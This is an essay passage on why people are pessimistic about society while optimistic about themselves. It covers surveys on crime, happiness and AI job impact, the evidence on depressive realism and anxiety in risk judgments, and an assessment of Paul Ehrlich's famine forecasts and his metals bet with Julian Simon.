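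Wrong guesses about other people's happiness are harder to excuse, because they can be checked against what those people report. Our World in Data's *Collective pessimism and our inability to guess the happiness of others* (2017) compares the share of people in each country who called themselves very or rather happy with the share their compatriots guessed. People guessed too low in every country. In South Korea, the average guess was 24%, but 90% called themselves happy. The highest guesses, in Canada and Norway, were 60%, which is lower than the 69% who called themselves happy in Hungary, the least happy country in the comparison.

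People may exaggerate their own happiness to pollsters, which would make the guesses closer to the truth than they appear. Our World in Data answers that people would then have to misreport their own happiness while assuming that others report theirs honestly. It adds that people are fairly good at judging how happy their friends are. As with the vaccination question, even random guesses would have come closer, averaging about twice the South Korean figure. So at least some of the gap is a real mistake about other people.

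### Where the mistake comes from

The most popular explanation is that people know their own lives directly and know the country mostly from the news. Ritchie pictures circles around each person, from partner and family out to the world. The further out the circle, the less a person knows about it and the more of that knowledge comes from reports of wars, murders and scandals.

American opinion about crime supports this. Gallup found that 65% of Republicans but only 37% of Democrats called national crime very or extremely serious in 2025, whereas the parties hardly differed about crime where they lived (11% and 9%). National opinion also moves with the presidency. Asher (2026) reports in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* that the share of Republicans who said crime had risen in the past year fell from 90% in 2024, under a Democratic president, to 35% in 2026,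 under a Republican one. Among Democrats it rose from 29% to 45%. Crime can't have gone up for one party and down for the other, so many of these people were probably repeating what they had heard or saying what they thought of the president. Distance seems to matter too. In a survey of 113,000 people described in *What Midterm Voters Said About Crime* (Asher, 2026), few thought crime was a major problem in their own community, but most thought it was one in big cities.

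However, local knowledge is not as good as this explanation implies. The Council on Criminal Justice compared decades of polls with crime figures and found that changes in perceived crime usually didn't match changes in actual crime, either nationally or locally, though both national and local perceptions did seem to follow large shifts in the homicide rate. In October 2026, after the largest recorded annual fall in violent crime, 46% of Americans said that crime had risen nationally and 33% said it had risen in their own area, according to The Good Men Project's *Americans Increasingly See Crime Declining, but Fears of Scams Persist, Survey Finds*. The 46% were wrong, but some of the 33% may have been right, because crime can rise in a few places while it falls overall.

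The circles of knowledge explanation also doesn't fit every comparison. In a European Parliament survey from November 2025, 52% of EU citizens were pessimistic about the future of the world and 41% about the future of their own country, as the explanation predicts. But only 39% were pessimistic about the future of the EU, according to To Vima, although most people must know less about the EU than about their own country.

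Another explanation is that people have more control over their own lives than over society. They can look for a better job or move house, but they can't do much about a war or a recession. De Vries and Hoffmann suggest that societal pessimism comes partly from a feeling that the country's problems are too complex for any one person to affect. In a British poll that Ritchie cites, 72% of people disagreed that they could influence decisions affecting the whole country, and 56% said the same about decisions affecting their local area.

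This account is plausible, but the best individual evidence for it fits poorly. Harford describes research by the economist Johannes Spinnewijn, who found that job seekers were too optimistic about finding work and too pessimistic about how much their own efforts would help. If a feeling of control produced their optimism, they should also have overestimated how much their efforts would help. Control also can't explain the guesses about happiness, because people can estimate how many South Koreans are happy without having any influence over them.

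The remaining explanation is *self-enhancement*, the wish to think well of oneself. Psychologists have used it to explain comparative optimism about personal risks and the *third-person effect*, people's tendency to judge that persuasion and other harmful influences affect others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison described this effect in 1983. A voter, for example, may think that propaganda is swaying the public but that she can see through it. In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) says that dozens of studies have confirmed the effect and that researchers generally attribute it to self-enhancement.

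The third-person effect could make people overrate the danger of propaganda or deepfakes to society, underrate the danger to themselves, or both. But it concerns comparisons between people, so it explains judgments about a country's prospects less well. People in France can think highly of themselves without thinking that France had a bad year. The effect also doesn't explain why Republicans change their minds about national crime when a Republican becomes president, or why the gap disappears in India and Argentina. Self-enhancement may well contribute, but unequal information explains more of the evidence.

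### My job and everybody else's

The same gap appears when people think about AI. In October 2025 the research group Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. According to Travis M.'s *Study Report*, 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern for society, and 35% did for their own lives. Of the respondents, 43% were more concerned about society, 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives, and 54% were equally concerned about both.

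This result is very lopsided, but it doesn't show that 43% of people underestimate their own risk. Someone who thinks AI is as likely to harm her as anyone else still has good reason to be more concerned about society, because society includes a few hundred million other people and the total harm would be much greater. It is therefore a little surprising that more than half of the participants gave the same answer to both questions.

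Ford, an economist at a Washington think tank, studied the gap using a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey. The survey asked employed Americans whether AI would have a major impact, a minor impact or none on workers generally and on themselves over the next 20 years. Of the roughly 5,100 people in Ford's analysis, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally, and 40% expected one on themselves.

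Ford writes about "concern" throughout, but the two answers he compares don't show whether people expect a major impact to be good or harmful. A programmer who expects AI to double her output and her salary would give the same answer as one who expects to lose her job.

He is more careful about whether the gap is a bias. To show that workers are too optimistic about themselves, one would have to know their true risk, and nobody does yet. Even if every worker judged her own exposure perfectly, differences between jobs would weaken the link between her two answers. Ford therefore looked at how the link changed with experience of AI, and set out three possibilities:

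- If using AI makes its consequences easier to imagine, heavy users should apply their view of workers in general to themselves more often.
- If people look for reassurance, heavy users should do so less often, because they have seen AI make mistakes and can tell themselves that it could never do their job.
- If people simply have a fixed habit of exempting themselves, use should make no difference.

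The results fitted the first possibility. The table gives the share of workers whom Ford's model predicted would expect a major impact on themselves.

| | Light AI users | Heavy AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Expected no major impact on workers generally | 9% | 9% |
| Expected a major impact on workers generally | 49% | 59% |
| Difference | 40 points | 50 points |

Ford calls the difference in the bottom row the "translation rate". He concludes that familiarity makes the danger feel personal and that the gap will probably close as more people use AI.

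I doubt the data can support this forecast. The survey ran less than three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so most people who said they used AI several times a day or almost constantly can't have meant chatbots. Many were probably thinking of things such as voice assistants and recommendations, and they would have learned little from these about whether AI could do their job.

Heavy users may also have jobs that AI is more likely to change. Ford replies that they would then have been more likely to expect a major impact on themselves whatever they thought about other workers, and the top row shows that they weren't. That doesn't follow, because an accountant who thinks AI will change very little for anybody has no reason to expect it to change her own work, even if software could easily do it. Her exposure matters only if she thinks AI will be powerful. Ford accepts that his data can't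 distinguish the explanation based on jobs from his own. He adds that causation could run the other way, since people who already see a connection between AI and their work may use it more.

### When nobody is exempt

A worker who expects AI to destroy millions of jobs can reasonably expect to keep her own, but she can't exempt herself from human extinction in the same way. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next 50 years, spread evenly over that period. If she is confident that she would otherwise live that long, she must put her own chance of being killed by AI at 10% or more. Her father, who expects to live another 25 years, can put his at about 5%. Only people who expect to die of something else first can consistently put their own risk below the risk of extinction.

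But the contradiction doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of being wiped out and herself a 1% chance of dying that way could be too pessimistic about humanity, too optimistic about herself, or wrong about both.

People's judgments about extinction could lean toward either optimism or pessimism. Extinction would mean the respondent's own death, and the updating experiments suggest that people give too little weight to bad news about their own risks. But people can learn about the danger only from the media and experts, and most have no control over it. If the gap comes from unequal information and control, people should be as pessimistic about extinction as they are about the state of the world.

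The wording of a question might determine whether people's answers show optimism about themselves or pessimism about society. A pollster could ask a random half of a sample for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2060, and the other half for the chance that they will die by 2060 because AI has wiped out humanity. The two averages should match after adjusting for people who would have died of other causes first. If the second were much lower, we would know that people rate their own risk as lower than other people's even when the event would kill everyone, but we still wouldn't know which average was closer to the truth.

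Surveys about the end of the world give some idea of what people believe when their own fate and society's would be the same. In 2012, when a supposed Mayan prophecy was in the news, an Ipsos poll for Reuters asked more than 16,000 people in 21 countries whether the world would end in their lifetime. About one in seven said yes. The share was 22% in the United States and Turkey, 8% in Great Britain and 6% in France. The French were among the least likely to expect the end of the world, although they are among the gloomiest people in Europe about their country. The comparison is rough because the polls on France's prospects came years later, but it suggests that pessimism about one's country and belief that the world will soon end need not go together.

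Most people in that poll did not expect to see the world end, but they may still have thought it was a real risk, since someone who put the chance at 10% would have had to answer no. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, instead asked people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for probabilities, and 24% put the chance of humans being wiped out within 100 years at 50% or more. Few of these people will live another 100 years, so they could give that answer and still expect to die of old age.

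Religion complicates these answers further. In a 2022 Pew survey, 39% of Americans said humanity was living in the end times. Many Christians expect the end of the world to bring the return of Christ, which they look forward to, so it would be odd to count their belief as pessimism. Their belief also doesn't depend on evidence about pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI.

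## Are depressed and anxious people more accurate?

If most people are a little too hopeful about their own lives, gloomier people might be closer to the truth. *Depressive realism* is the hypothesis that mildly depressed people judge some matters more accurately than others do. It came from experiments that used a button and a light and did not ask participants to forecast anything.

### The button and the light

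In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to estimate, after a series of rounds, how much control they had had over a light. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* reports that in each round a student could press a button or leave it alone, and the light then came on or stayed off.

True control is the difference between two conditional probabilities:

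Δ*P* = *P*(light | press) − *P*(light | no press)

Suppose a student presses the button in 20 of 40 rounds. The light comes on in 15 of those 20 rounds and in 15 of the 20 rounds in which she doesn't press, so her control is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. She may feel in control because the light followed her press 15 times, but it came on just as often when she didn't press. If it had come on in only 5 of the rounds without a press, her control would have been 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, or 50%.

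Alloy and Abramson found that mildly depressed students were better at recognising that they had no control over whether a light came on, while the other students thought they had some. This illusion appears only when the light comes on often. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports that people without control rate their control closer to zero when the light rarely comes on.

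The depressed students may have been right without being more clear-sighted. They may have pressed the button less, perhaps only because they lacked the motivation, and so had better evidence of what it did. A student who presses in 36 of the 40 rounds has only four rounds in which to see what happens when she doesn't. About a quarter of the time, the light will come on in two or fewer of those four, and the button will seem to raise the chance of light by at least 25 percentage points. For a student who presses in half the rounds, a coincidence that large happens only about 1% of the time.

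The students who claimed control may have been right. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments in which the original effect appeared only when the light came on often and the pauses between rounds were long. During a pause, nobody presses and the light stays off. Suppose the student in the example counts the pauses as 40 more occasions without a press. The light then came on in 15 of those 60 occasions, or 25%, compared with 75% after a press, so she had 50% control. By this count, the depressed students had ignored some of the evidence.

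People can also do well on the task without watching the light. Someone who always answers "no control" will be exactly right whenever true control is zero, and 50 points too low when it is 50%.

### Later tests

Moore and Fresco's *Depressive realism* (2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants. Depressed people were more accurate, but only by 0.07 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a depressed person picked at random would be more accurate than a non-depressed one about 52% of the time. Both groups were too positive on average, but the depressed group was less so. Studies without an objective standard of accuracy were more likely to find the effect, which weakens the evidence, because those studies can show only that depressed people give gloomier answers.

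*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev et al., 2022) reports a preregistered repeat of the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students. Some participants had no control over a light that came on a quarter or three quarters of the time, and others had some control. The researchers found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms had weaker illusions of control or were less overconfident about their scores on an intelligence test. Among the online workers, the more depressed people overestimated their control, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, though the researchers suspect that anxiety was responsible.

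Alloy objected that the team had repeated only the second of her four experiments, which had the least robust findings. But according to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, she said that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions and rejected the popular idea that depressed people see the world more accurately in general.

The largest review so far, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), combined 151 samples with 33,043 people and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. They tended to do better on complex tasks and when judging themselves or their control over something, and worse on simple tasks, on judgments about anything other than themselves, and when their depression was severe. Studies that didn't mention depressive realism were more likely to find that depressed people did worse, so researchers interested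 in the idea may have chosen tasks that favoured it.

The university's press release, published by Asia Research News as *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*, was more positive than the overall result. Its example of a complex task was spotting liars on video. Forecasting a catastrophe is also complex, which should favour depressed people, but it isn't a judgment about oneself, which should count against them.

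The LessWrong post *Moderately more than you wanted to know* describes a study of sports forecasts that comes closer to the question. Depressed people made worse forecasts than other people and strayed further from the base rates, especially for rare events, which they expected to happen more often. The post suggests that the result may be specific to sport, but a tendency to overrate rare events would be a serious handicap in judging warnings of catastrophe.

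### Depression and estimates of risk

People usually revise estimates of their own risks more after good news than after bad. In 2014 Korn and colleagues gave the belief-updating task to people with major depression, who did not show this tendency. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, were the first outside the original research group to repeat the experiment, with 54 depressed and 56 healthy adults in Britain. For misfortunes, the healthy group revised their estimates by 12.5 percentage points after good news and 8.0 after bad, while the depressed group revised theirs by 10.5 and 11.3.

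The depressed group looks even-handed by this measure, but its members had made larger errors to begin with when the news was good, and so had further to move. Hobbs and colleagues therefore divided each group's revisions by its original errors. On average, healthy people closed 52% of the gap after good news and 36% after bad. Depressed people closed 38% and 54%, which is almost the same bias in reverse. (The statistical dispute about this task applies here too, and Hobbs and colleagues say that the effect of depression may need further validation once researchers agree on a better measure.)

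People's first estimates, made before they saw any averages, are more useful for judging accuracy. The last column of the table follows from the errors Hobbs and colleagues report.

| | Healthy group | Depressed group | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad events | 35.8% | 44.6% | about 31% |
| Good events | 40.5% | 33.4% | about 24% |

Depressed and healthy people both guessed too high for everything, perhaps because guesses about less common events tend toward the middle of the scale. Depressed people guessed about 9 points higher than healthy people for bad events and about 7 points lower for good events. This made them less accurate about bad events but more accurate about good ones, so the researchers would have found depressive realism if they had asked only about good events.

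Someone who is always pessimistic will seem insightful when other people are too optimistic or when things turn out badly. A person who predicts a recession every year will be right about the next one, and may be one of the few who predicted it. To tell whether she knows anything about the economy, we would also have to look at her predictions for the years without a recession.

The averages in the table describe the population, but depressed people may face higher risks. In this sample, 26% of the depressed group were unemployed, compared with 11% of the healthy group, and the depressed group had more experience of the listed misfortunes. Some of their extra 9 points may therefore have been justified.

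A fairer test compares people's forecasts with what later happens to them. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Maffly-Kipp and colleagues in which 372 adults estimated the chance that each of 40 common events, such as a headache or a gift, would happen to them in the next month. A month later, they reported which ones had happened. People with many depressive symptoms had underestimated how many good events they would experience, while people with few symptoms had overestimated. People with more symptoms were also less accurate about bad events, but they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate them. Depressed people readily raised their expectations after something good happened, but often lowered them again a month later. Their revised expectations about bad events tended to last.

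### What anxiety does

The depressed people in the study by Hobbs and colleagues were also very anxious. They scored 13.4 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire, compared with 1.8 for the healthy group. Their higher estimates of bad events could therefore have come from anxiety, depression or both.

In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate anxiety by creating it in the laboratory. They gave 19 people difficult math problems and told them they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges. Another 16 got easy problems and expected to write an essay that nobody would judge. Everyone then did the updating task with 40 misfortunes, such as burglary and card fraud.

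The threatened group's first estimates of how likely misfortunes were averaged 29.8%, not significantly different from the calm group's 31.1%. Across both groups, first estimates were close to the true averages. But in the calm group, the size of people's revisions matched the size of their errors better after good news than after bad. This gap disappeared in the threatened group because people's revisions there matched their errors more closely after bad news, even though misfortunes such as burglary had nothing to do with the speech.

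That is some evidence that anxious people learn better from bad news, but it doesn't show that they end up with more accurate beliefs. The measure is a correlation between errors and revisions, so someone who always moves a tenth of the way to the true figure gets the same perfect score as someone who moves all the way.

Garrett and colleagues also tested 28 Colorado firefighters on duty. The more anxious ones showed less of the usual bias toward good news. In one analysis, they responded more to bad news and less to good news, which would eventually make a person too pessimistic. The pandemic may have had a similar effect on many people. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports that the bias toward good news faded during the outbreak and returned afterwards. People became more even-handed partly because they responded less to good news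 than they had before.

### Judging a warning by its author's mood

An anxious person's warning can be evidence of a real threat even if anxious people raise the alarm too easily, which is the simplest reason a critic could give for dismissing it. Suppose a calm expert warns about 60% of real threats and 10% of harmless ones, while an anxious expert warns about 80% and 40%. If 5% of suspected threats are real, a warning from the calm expert raises the probability to 24%. A warning from the anxious expert raises it to about 10%, which is still nearly double the original 5%. To ignore her warning completely, a critic would have to believe that she is as likely to warn about a harmless threat as a real one.

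If the author gives a probability, the critic can try to correct it for mood. In the study by Hobbs and colleagues, the depressed group's average estimate for bad events corresponds to odds about 1.4 times the healthy group's. Nobody has shown that this factor applies to forecasts of catastrophe, but if it did, correcting for it would lower a depressed forecaster's 10% to about 7%. Subtracting 9 percentage points instead would turn 10% into 1%, and 5% into a negative number. The change from 10% to 7% is much smaller than the thousandfold disagreement at NASA.

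A forecast can also cause anxiety. A researcher who concludes that AI might kill her children has good reason to be anxious, and a critic who counts her anxiety against her would be penalising her for believing her own conclusion. Her anxiety would be more suspicious if she had been anxious about everything long before she studied AI. Even then, readers can check whatever reasoning she has published. Feynman's argument about the shuttle relied on a count of earlier rocket failures, which readers can check without knowing his state of mind.

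Some people instead trust a gloomy author because she seems free of the illusions that comfort everyone else. The research offers almost no support for this. Based on the two meta-analyses, if we always sided with the more depressed of two judges, we would pick the more accurate one between 47% and 52% of the time. The original finding was also about overrating one's own control, and a person can know that she has no control over AI without knowing whether it is dangerous.

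The updating experiments were about personal misfortunes, so they can't show how much mood changes estimates of the risk from AI. A researcher could find out by measuring people's anxiety before they have read much about AI, giving them all the same arguments, and then asking them to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Measuring anxiety first would help distinguish people who were already anxious and found the arguments convincing from people whom the arguments made anxious.

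## Ehrlich's famine forecasts and his bet with Simon

The economist Julian Simon expected people to become richer and better fed, but he struggled with depression for much of his life (Kirchner, 2025, *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*). His opponent Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who expected hundreds of millions of people to starve, was an affable and witty guest on American television. Their moods would have been a poor guide to which of them was right, but both men made forecasts that we can compare with what happened.

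### What Ehrlich predicted

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He argued that growing more food might save many lives but would only delay the disaster unless countries also controlled their populations.

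Ehrlich based his argument on how quickly populations were doubling. The world's population was doubling about every 37 years, and the populations of most poor countries every 20 to 35 years. A country whose population doubles in 25 years must double its food, roads, power and doctors in that time to maintain its standard of living. Ehrlich believed that food production in poor countries was already falling behind.

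He also calculated that 900 more years of such growth would put about 100 people on every square yard of the Earth's surface, including the sea. The calculation shows that growth must eventually stop, through fewer births or more deaths, but not when. Ehrlich thought the next nine years would "probably tell the story".

Ehrlich rarely gave probabilities, though his wording in the prologue implies near certainty. He did give odds in a 1971 speech, saying he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* notes that he told readers to treat the book's detailed scenarios as possibilities, not predictions. But in 1970 he also told CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity.

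The famine forecast is easier to test than most warnings because it included a date and a rough death toll. If 200 million people had starved over ten years in a world of about 4 billion, the annual death rate would have risen by 5 per 1,000 people. That is an increase of around 40% from the 1968 rate of about 12 per 1,000.

### What happened to hunger and death rates

The economist Stephen Devereux, cited in Smithsonian magazine, counted four to five million famine deaths in the 1970s, most of them caused by war. Even five million is a fortieth of 200 million. The count may omit people who died of long-term hunger outside a famine. Ehrlich thought that at least 3.5 million people a year were already starving, but ten years at that rate would make 35 million, still far below his forecast.

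The world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and life expectancy rose from 57 to 73 years, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*. The population also aged, which by itself would have raised the death rate. The population more than doubled, yet the food available per person rose by more than a third.

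Reason also reports that undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. The second figure appears to cover the whole world, and if so, the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Smithsonian magazine gives worldwide figures for both dates, which show a fall from about one person in four when the book appeared to about one in ten half a century later.

Farmers fed the larger population mainly by growing more on the same land. Average crop yields have tripled in six decades (Our World in Data, 2025). Much of the early increase came from the Green Revolution, a campaign by governments and research institutes to supply poor countries with high-yielding wheat and rice, pesticides, and machinery. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* notes that Norman Borlaug, one of the campaign's leaders, said in his 1970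 Nobel lecture that the Green Revolution had only bought some time, which was also Ehrlich's view.

### Wrong, early or averted?

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been basically wrong. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), he and his wife Anne, who had helped write the original book without credit, argued that the book's message was even more important than it had been forty years earlier. He later told Smithsonian magazine that people kept quoting his scenarios as predictions. He disputed that none of them had come true, citing famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa. He regarded the fall in hunger as temporary.

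The first defence applies to the scenarios but not to the prologue, where Ehrlich predicted mass starvation without conditions. The famines he mentioned were real and terrible, but he had forecast a large rise in the global death rate.

The argument resumed when Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93. The *New York Times* obituary said his predictions had "proved premature", and a *Los Angeles Times* columnist asked which predictions those were. *Down To Earth* was more sympathetic, calling his warnings overstated but plausible at the time. In November, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objected that the tribute had treated him mainly as a butterfly researcher.

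A forecast is "premature" if events are moving toward it more slowly than expected, but hunger and death rates fell. Ehrlich also changed the date of the famines to "the 1970s and 1980s" in the revised edition of *The Population Bomb*. If a forecaster can always postpone the disaster, good news can never count against the forecast.

Some of his defenders say instead that warnings like his help to prevent what they predict. They have a point, because the danger was real and many more people might well have starved without the new crops. But Borlaug had been breeding wheat since the 1940s, so he can't have been acting on a book from 1968. Ehrlich's forecast was still wrong, because he had said that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

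### Population control by force

Ehrlich wanted the United States to control its own population through incentives and penalties, or "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He also wanted it to use its political power to push other countries into population control.

Several governments used compulsion. According to Smithsonian magazine, many Indian states in the 1970s and 1980s refused water, electricity, ration cards or medical care to people who had not been sterilised. India's campaign sterilised more than eight million people in about a year, dated to 1975 by the magazine and to 1976–77 by Demsas. China's one-child policy led to huge numbers of coerced abortions, possibly 100 million. In Egypt, Tunisia, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, health workers' pay depended on how many contraceptive coils they inserted.

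Ehrlich's responsibility for this is harder to establish. His book, which documents what he advocated, sold about three million copies, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* many times. Smithsonian magazine says that the book fuelled the movement behind the abuses. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, goes further and says that his work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Dorling also credits the book with helping to make contraception more widely available. Neither account traces a particular decision by the Indian or Chinese government to anything Ehrlich wrote.

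Other people were also spreading the alarm. Ehrlich took his title from a pamphlet that a businessman's fund had been distributing since 1954, with over two million copies in print. Organisations including the World Bank and the International Planned Parenthood Federation paid for programmes to reduce births, and the World Bank's president praised India's efforts. These governments might have done the same if Ehrlich had never written about population.

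Ehrlich did not consider himself responsible, and Smithsonian magazine accepts that he never advocated the programmes' brutality. That distinction is rather slight, because he had endorsed compulsion in his prologue and, according to Demsas, wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help India sterilise men who already had several children.

The sterilisations also can't explain why the famines he forecast didn't happen. Children whose births India's campaign prevented would have been infants at most when the 1970s ended, and would have eaten very little.

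### The bet

Ehrlich and Simon spent the 1970s arguing in print about whether a growing population would exhaust the world's resources. Simon accepted that more people could cause temporary shortages of materials, but he expected people to respond to high prices by using less, finding new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling, until the materials were cheaper than before the shortages.

In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich consulted his colleagues John Holdren and John Harte, and chose ten years and five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The two sides imagined spending $200 on each metal, or $1,000 in total. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon.

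Over the decade the world's population grew by 850 million, the largest increase in history according to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*. All five metals became cheaper anyway. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Published accounts differ on how far prices fell. Human Progress puts the fall at 36%, and Reason says it was more than 50%. The higher figure probably comes from dividing the $576 cheque by the basket's original cost of $1,000, which gives 58%. But the cheque seems to have been in 1990 dollars, while the $1,000 was in 1980 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so the original cost was equivalent to about $1,580 in 1990, and $576 is about 36% of that.

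| | In 1980 dollars | In 1990 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the metals in 1980 | $1,000 | $1,580 |
| Cost of the same metals in 1990 | $635 | $1,004 |
| Fall | $365 | $576 |
| Fall as a share of the 1980 cost | 36% | 36% |

The prices of the individual metals also support the lower figure. Hannah Ritchie reports them in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by 20 to 25%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. For the five to average 58%, nickel and chromium would have had to fall by about a third each even if tin and tungsten had become free. (Ritchie herself treats the $576 as a fall from $1,000, which her own figures for the metals rule out.)

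### Would Simon usually have won?

Economists have since replayed the bet with other starting years. *Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) applied the original rules to every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. *Luck or insight*, a reply by Pooley and Tupy (2020), used data to 2019 but measured prices in hours of work instead of inflation-adjusted dollars. Ritchie adjusted for inflation and scored each metal separately.

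| Analysis | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket, adjusted for inflation | Ehrlich wins 61% of periods |
| Pooley and Tupy | Basket, in hours of work | Simon wins 54% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | Basket, in hours of work | Simon wins 70% |
| Ritchie | Each metal, adjusted for inflation | About even |

Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky. The 1980s were among the 15 worst for Ehrlich of the 98 ten-year periods they examined. On average, he would have made 10.5% over ten years. He would also have won 59% of 25-year bets.

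But the 98 periods overlap heavily. Bets starting in 1950 and 1951, for example, share nine years, so the data contain only about ten separate decades. If each man had an even chance in every decade, Ehrlich would win at least six out of ten 38% of the time. His lead is therefore weak evidence that metals were getting scarcer. In an earlier analysis of ten separate decades, which Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon would have won five.

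The design of the basket also favours Ehrlich slightly. Suppose it holds $200 each of two metals, and over ten years one doubles in price and the other halves. The basket is worth $500 instead of $400, so Ehrlich wins. The two men then make a new bet with $200 of each metal, and over the next decade both metals return to their original prices. One has halved and the other has doubled, so the basket is again worth $500. Ehrlich wins both bets, although neither metal costs more than it did twenty years earlier. This may help explain why he does better in the study by Kiel and colleagues than when Ritchie scores the metals separately.

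In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski (2022) analyse the wager as an investment. They treat Simon as a short seller, someone who profits if an asset loses value. A short seller can gain at most the asset's starting price, here $1,000, but has no limit on losses. Based on what each man could have known in 1980, Emmett and Grabowski find that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chooses his metals and the amounts carefully.

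Pooley and Tupy measure prices in hours of work, which favours Simon. If a metal's price rises 10% faster than inflation over a decade while wages rise 20% faster, a worker needs about 8% less time to earn enough to buy it. Ehrlich would win under the rules he agreed to, but Simon would win if the bet were settled in hours of work. In their data, the basket's price in dollars rose about 30-fold between 1900 and 2019, but blue-collar hourly pay rose about 236-fold, so the basket's price in hours of work fell by 87%. This is good evidence that metals became easier to afford, but weaker evidence that they became more plentiful, since wages can rise for reasons unrelated to mining.

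The 70% figure also depends on which years count as wartime. The original contract was void if the United States was at war when the bet ended, and Pooley and Tupy apply this clause to Vietnam and the War on Terror as well as the world wars. According to the full text on Human Progress, this removes 37 of their 110 bets. Their percentages imply that Simon would have won only about nine of these. There is a case for leaving out years when armies were buying up metal, but the War on Terror overlapped with a boom in metal prices driven mostly by China's industrialisation.

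Longer records are more useful than these win rates because both men made claims about the long run. Ritchie finds that inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals were close to their 1900 levels in recent years, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. Kirchner found that an index of 42 commodities was lower in 2024 than in 1980, though copper and chromium were more expensive. He also reports a modest upward trend since 1950, and says that among the five metals, only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900. Both writers side with Simon. The evidence fits his view better than Ehrlich's, but he expected materials to get cheaper, and prices have stayed roughly flat.

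The original bet adds little evidence that Simon was right about resources. Suppose he would win such a bet in 60% of decades if he was right and in 40% if Ehrlich was. Someone who was undecided should then have become only 60% confident in Simon's view after he won. The result is stronger evidence against Ehrlich's bolder claim that severe shortages were imminent.

### The bet that Simon declined

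Ehrlich declined Simon's offer of another bet on raw materials. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed 15 wagers for the decade to 2004. Their predictions included less cropland, firewood and ocean-caught fish per person, more deaths from AIDS, and a wider gap between the world's richest and poorest people.

Simon refused Ehrlich and Schneider's offer. He said it was like wanting to bet on whether Olympic athletes would improve and being offered a bet on the weather or the state of the track instead. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) found in *Care to Wager Again* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, with three unclear. With more recent data, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, partly because AIDS deaths rose as predicted and then fell sharply.

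The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Truth Serum* that several of these changes would also happen if Simon were right, so they can't help us choose between his theory and Ehrlich's. People burn less firewood as they get richer, and a growing population will usually have less cropland per person.

Simon said he would prefer to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, food supply and food prices. He would have won nearly all of those bets, losing only on skin cancer. These measures are the better test of *The Population Bomb*, because Ehrlich had predicted that more people would die. They are less useful for testing his later claim that people were damaging the natural systems they depend on, since such damage could build up for decades while life expectancy rose.

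### Copper and famine

Metal prices are a noisy measure even of scarcity. Kiel and colleagues list recessions, cartels, speculation and political upheaval among the things that move them. Some of that noise cancels out over a century, so the long record is fairly good evidence that miners and manufacturers have so far kept up with a great increase in demand for these metals, though future supplies could still be harder to find.

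Metal prices are much weaker evidence about hunger. Ritchie finds it puzzling that Ehrlich, who wrote so much about food, agreed to bet on metals. Ehrlich later said he would have preferred an environmental measure. War caused most of the famine deaths of the 1970s, and it can starve a country regardless of metal prices.

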